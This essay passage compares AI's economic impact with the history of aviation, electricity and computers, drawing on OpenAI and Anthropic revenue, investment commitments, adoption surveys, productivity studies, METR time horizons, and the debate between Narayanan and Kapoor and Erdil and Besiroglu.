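OpenAI is still private, and its revenue figures are less reliable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for its third-quarter figure and adds that the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. Reports in September had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion in October. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks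 fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) explains that the higher number seems to have included gross revenue from partnerships, and that annualised revenue usually means one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Multiplying the third-quarter figure by four gives $40 billion. Depending on the report, a reader could therefore put OpenAI's yearly revenue at $40 billion, $50 billion or $70 billion in the same month.

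At their third-quarter pace, the two companies together take in about $108 billion a year, or about 0.09 per cent of the world's roughly $120 trillion output. Anthropic prefers a narrower comparison, with the value that knowledge workers produce. It estimates that value at more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The two companies' revenue is 0.27 per cent of $40 trillion.

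Revenue would have to grow about elevenfold to reach 1 per cent of world output. That would take about a year and a half at 47 per cent a quarter, the rate at which both companies grew between the second and third quarters. It would take more than three years at 20 per cent a quarter and more than six at 10 per cent. I put little weight on these estimates, because Anthropic's growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent in a single quarter. Still, US airlines took about 75 years to reach 1 per cent of a single country's GDP, and AI companies' growth would have to slow enormously for them to take nearly as long.

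Revenue can also understate or overstate what people gain from AI. It omits any benefit to the 91.5 per cent of ChatGPT users who pay nothing. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so use grew faster than sales. The total also leaves out other companies that sell AI. However, a customer who pays for a tool may get nothing from it.

The DC-3, which could cover its own costs, came 33 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Anthropic reported an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, about six years after GPT-3. It then lost $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributes mostly to having to buy computing power at short notice and at high prices. OpenAI is far from covering its costs, with an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. By the DC-3's standard, one company has reached economic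 significance, much faster than aviation did, but only for one quarter.

### What investors spend

Capital spending is much larger than revenue. Mukunda puts it at roughly $760 billion for Alphabet, Amazon and other big technology companies. That equals about 2.4 per cent of US GDP, though not all of it is spent on AI in the United States. Measured by investment, AI is already economically significant.

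Investment is an unreliable measure, though, because it reflects what buyers expect from a technology, and American aeroplane makers saw how quickly that can change when wartime orders stopped. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, much of it stretching to 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic can easily pay this if its growth continues, but if growth stops, it will have committed to buying far more than it needs.

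An airline could drop its option on a Concorde at little cost, so these commitments are a stronger signal of belief than the options were, but they still signal only belief. The Korea Times reports that some investors had begun to doubt whether the returns would justify the spending, and quotes an analyst who thought part of the demand for Anthropic's shares came from fear of missing out.

### Who uses AI, and for how much

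*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) calls the speed of AI's adoption unprecedented. In 2025, 40 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 per cent two years earlier. Most American homes did not have a personal computer until twenty years after the first mass-market model went on sale in 1981. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

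*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, compares the adoption of generative AI with that of the PC and the internet. They surveyed Americans in August 2024 and found that almost 40 per cent of adults under 65 had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached about 20 per cent in 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out.

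Most of this difference may be real, but the comparison favors AI. A family that wanted a computer in 1981 had to spend a large part of a month's wages on it. A family that wants to try ChatGPT needs only a web browser, which it already has because it bought a computer and an internet connection years ago. AI therefore spread quickly partly because people had already adopted the two slower technologies, computers and the internet. The comparison also counts from the release of ChatGPT, and counting from GPT-3 instead would add two and a half years to AI's adoption time.

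The share of firms using AI is lower than the share of employees using it, partly because big firms, which employ many people, adopt it sooner, and partly because workers try it without waiting for their employers. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on a Census Bureau survey question that did not change over that period.

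None of these surveys measures how much people use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and a programmer who hands it most of her work both count as users. Anthropic's revenue comes from deep use in a small part of the economy. Its existing customers raised their spending about ninefold in the year to September 2026, which is hard to explain if they were only experimenting. But only about 11,900 customers had spent $100,000 or more in the past year, and Appel and colleagues found that coding was by far the largest use of Claude, at 36 per cent of conversations.

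The differences between countries look more like those seen with earlier technologies. In 2025, Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much per working-age person as India did, and Comin and Hobijn would have expected rich countries to lead. But these figures cover only one company's product, and people in India may prefer others.

### What happens to productivity

Studies of particular jobs have found productivity gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), followed customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The workers solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most.

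Gains of this kind can shrink before they reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. This looks a lot like Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. It also resembles a factory in 1900 that had installed an electric motor but still used the old shafts to drive its machines.

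Daniel Sichel's method for computers suggests that we should not expect to see AI in the national productivity figures yet. If half of the two companies' revenue comes from the United States, which would be about 0.17 per cent of US GDP, and the amount of AI in use doubles in a year, AI's direct contribution to growth would be about 0.17 percentage points. That is less than the 0.26 that Sichel found for computers when Solow's remark was still true. Both assumptions are rough, but even if they are off by a factor of two, an effect that small is very hard to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of productivity growth. The figures would therefore be poor evidence either that AI is useless or that it caused a good year for productivity.

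### Flight times and time horizons

People who want a forecast from the Wright comparison could look at growth rates instead of dates. The Wrights' longest flight rose from 59 seconds in December 1903 to 39 minutes 24 seconds in October 1905. That is a 40-fold increase, or about 5.3 doublings, in just under 22 months:

21.6 ÷ log₂(2,364 ÷ 59) ≈ 4.1 months per doubling

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that time horizons have recently doubled about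 every four months.

The match is almost exact, but the Wrights' later flights are a reason not to conclude that AI is now where flight was in 1905. From October 1905 to December 31, 1908, when Wilbur made his longest flight of that year, the record doubled about every 21 months. That flight lasted 2 hours 20 minutes. If the record had kept doubling every four months, the flight would have lasted three weeks.

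The slowdown in the Wright brothers' progress doesn't show that AI's progress is about to slow, either. The brothers stopped flying for two and a half years in the middle of that period to protect a sale, and no AI company has done anything like that. To apply either of their growth rates to AI, a forecaster would need a reason to expect flight lengths and AI time horizons to grow in the same way, and I can't find one. The flights got longer as the brothers learned to control their machine and kept its engine running, while time horizons get longer as companies train larger models with more computing power and better methods. Any quantity that grows steadily has a doubling time, so if a forecaster compares enough quantities, some of their doubling times will match.

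Flight duration is the time an aircraft spent in the air, while an AI system's time horizon is based on how long its tasks take a person. A system with a 39-minute horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 39 minutes, and it may need only two minutes to finish one.

Flight duration also stopped mattering once aeroplanes could stay up long enough to go somewhere. In 1958 and 1959 two men kept a small Cessna in the air over the American south-west for 64 days, refuelling from a truck, but airlines took no notice because passengers cared about cost and safety. Time horizons might similarly stop mattering if reliability or the price of each task turns out to be what holds customers back. A more immediate problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks.

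The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. AI systems would reach that length around the middle of 2027 at four months per doubling, or near the end of 2032 at the Wrights' later pace. The history of flight gives no basis for choosing between these rates. AI's own record is a better guide, and for now it supports the faster one.

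### AI as a normal technology

The two main positions on what follows disagree about whether the economic histories of electricity and computers apply to AI at all.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy only as fast as people and institutions change. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant. They separate inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. A laboratory can make quick progress on the first while the last takes decades, as it did when factories adopted electricity.

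In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are unimpressed by the adoption figures, because the use Bick and his colleagues found amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and airlines have to gather evidence slowly before they trust a new system.

Appel and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fast adoption, but one of their findings supports the view that AI will spread slowly. Firms that want Claude to do complicated work have to give it the right background information, which is often scattered across old systems or in employees' heads. Collecting it can require costly changes to a firm's data and organisation. These changes are the kind of complementary investment that David described.

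### AI that replaces workers

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI would depart from the pattern of earlier technologies if it could replace workers in general. Electric motors and computers made workers more productive, but neither they nor any other earlier technology removed the need for human workers.

The limit is easy to see in a standard model of the economy, in which output depends on labour *L* and capital *K*:

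*Y* = *A* *L*⁰·⁷ *K*⁰·³

If a country doubles its machines and buildings but has the same number of workers, its output rises by only 23 per cent (2⁰·³ ≈ 1.23). Each further doubling helps no more than that, so investment alone can't produce rapid growth for long. People take about twenty years to raise and train. But if companies can build digital workers as they build machines, the country can double both, and its output doubles too. It can then invest part of that output in more workers and machines, and repeat the process.

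Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap a digital worker must be for this to produce explosive growth, which they define as world output at least 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year. Output would then double about every 2.6 years, faster than in the four-year doubling that Christiano expects to come first. If *c* is the cost of a digital worker in dollars and *s* is the share of output that people save and invest, the condition is

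*c* ≤ 150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

Dividing an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs by how much computation a dollar buys in a year gives about $15,000 per worker. At that figure, the condition holds if people save at least 20 per cent of output, as many countries do.

The result is sensitive to that estimate. If a digital worker needed three times as much computation, people would have to save 43 per cent of what they produced, and if it needed ten times as much, they would have to save all of it. Kokotajlo's comparison of engines and brains had the same weakness. Cheaper chips would lower the required saving, but Erdil and Besiroglu assumed constant prices.

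In their other main argument, AI workers can also look for better technology, which makes all the other workers more productive. New ideas get harder to find, but by their estimate not fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating. Suppose that doubling the capital stock, including digital workers, would multiply output by 2⁰·⁸ with technology unchanged. Judging from US data, doubling research effort eventually improves technology by a factor of about 2⁰·³². Together these multiply output by 2¹·¹², or about 2.17, so doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. Growth accelerates whenever the two exponents add up to more than one.

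They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on using economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They consider regulation a serious obstacle, but are less patient with people who predict a bottleneck without saying how much growth it would allow.

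### The crux

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what happens when people have to fit a new tool into their work, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider a tool that can do the work itself, including the work of adopting it. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI that can replace labour broadly is coming, and whether anything other than labour would still be scarce once it arrived.

Mukunda draws a different lesson from the Wright brothers than most people do, and thinks a great deal would still be scarce. He says Langley had the money and the stronger engine, but the Wrights won because they constantly tested and corrected their work. He argues that intelligence needs feedback, so AI has done best in fields like mathematics and coding, where it gets answers quickly. A cancer drug trial takes years, however clever its designers are. He also points out that Los Alamos, with its famous physicists,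 accounted for only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent.

Mukunda's bottlenecks are a strong argument against expecting intelligence alone to transform the economy. They are a weaker argument against Erdil and Besiroglu, whose digital workers would have to build and run the plants as well. If AI stays mostly on computers, the bottlenecks will hold growth well below 30 per cent a year. If it can direct robots that do physical work cheaply, it can ease many of them by building more of what is scarce, but drug trials will still have to wait the years that patients take to respond.

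The evidence since 2025 does not settle which of the two positions is right, but it has made the simplest form of the slower one harder to defend. Customers who raise their spending ninefold in a year are reorganising faster than factory owners with working shafts ever did. World output, however, is still growing at about 3 per cent a year. That does not refute Erdil and Besiroglu, since the AI they describe does not exist yet, but the economic record so far can be explained without their model.

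The most suggestive evidence may be the growth in one-person firms. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis that found their number had jumped by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute credits AI tools that let one person do work that used to need several. If that is right, AI is already substituting for employees on a small scale. The pattern also resembles the Keating Wheel Company's early adoption of electricity, since a new firm has no old way of working to protect.
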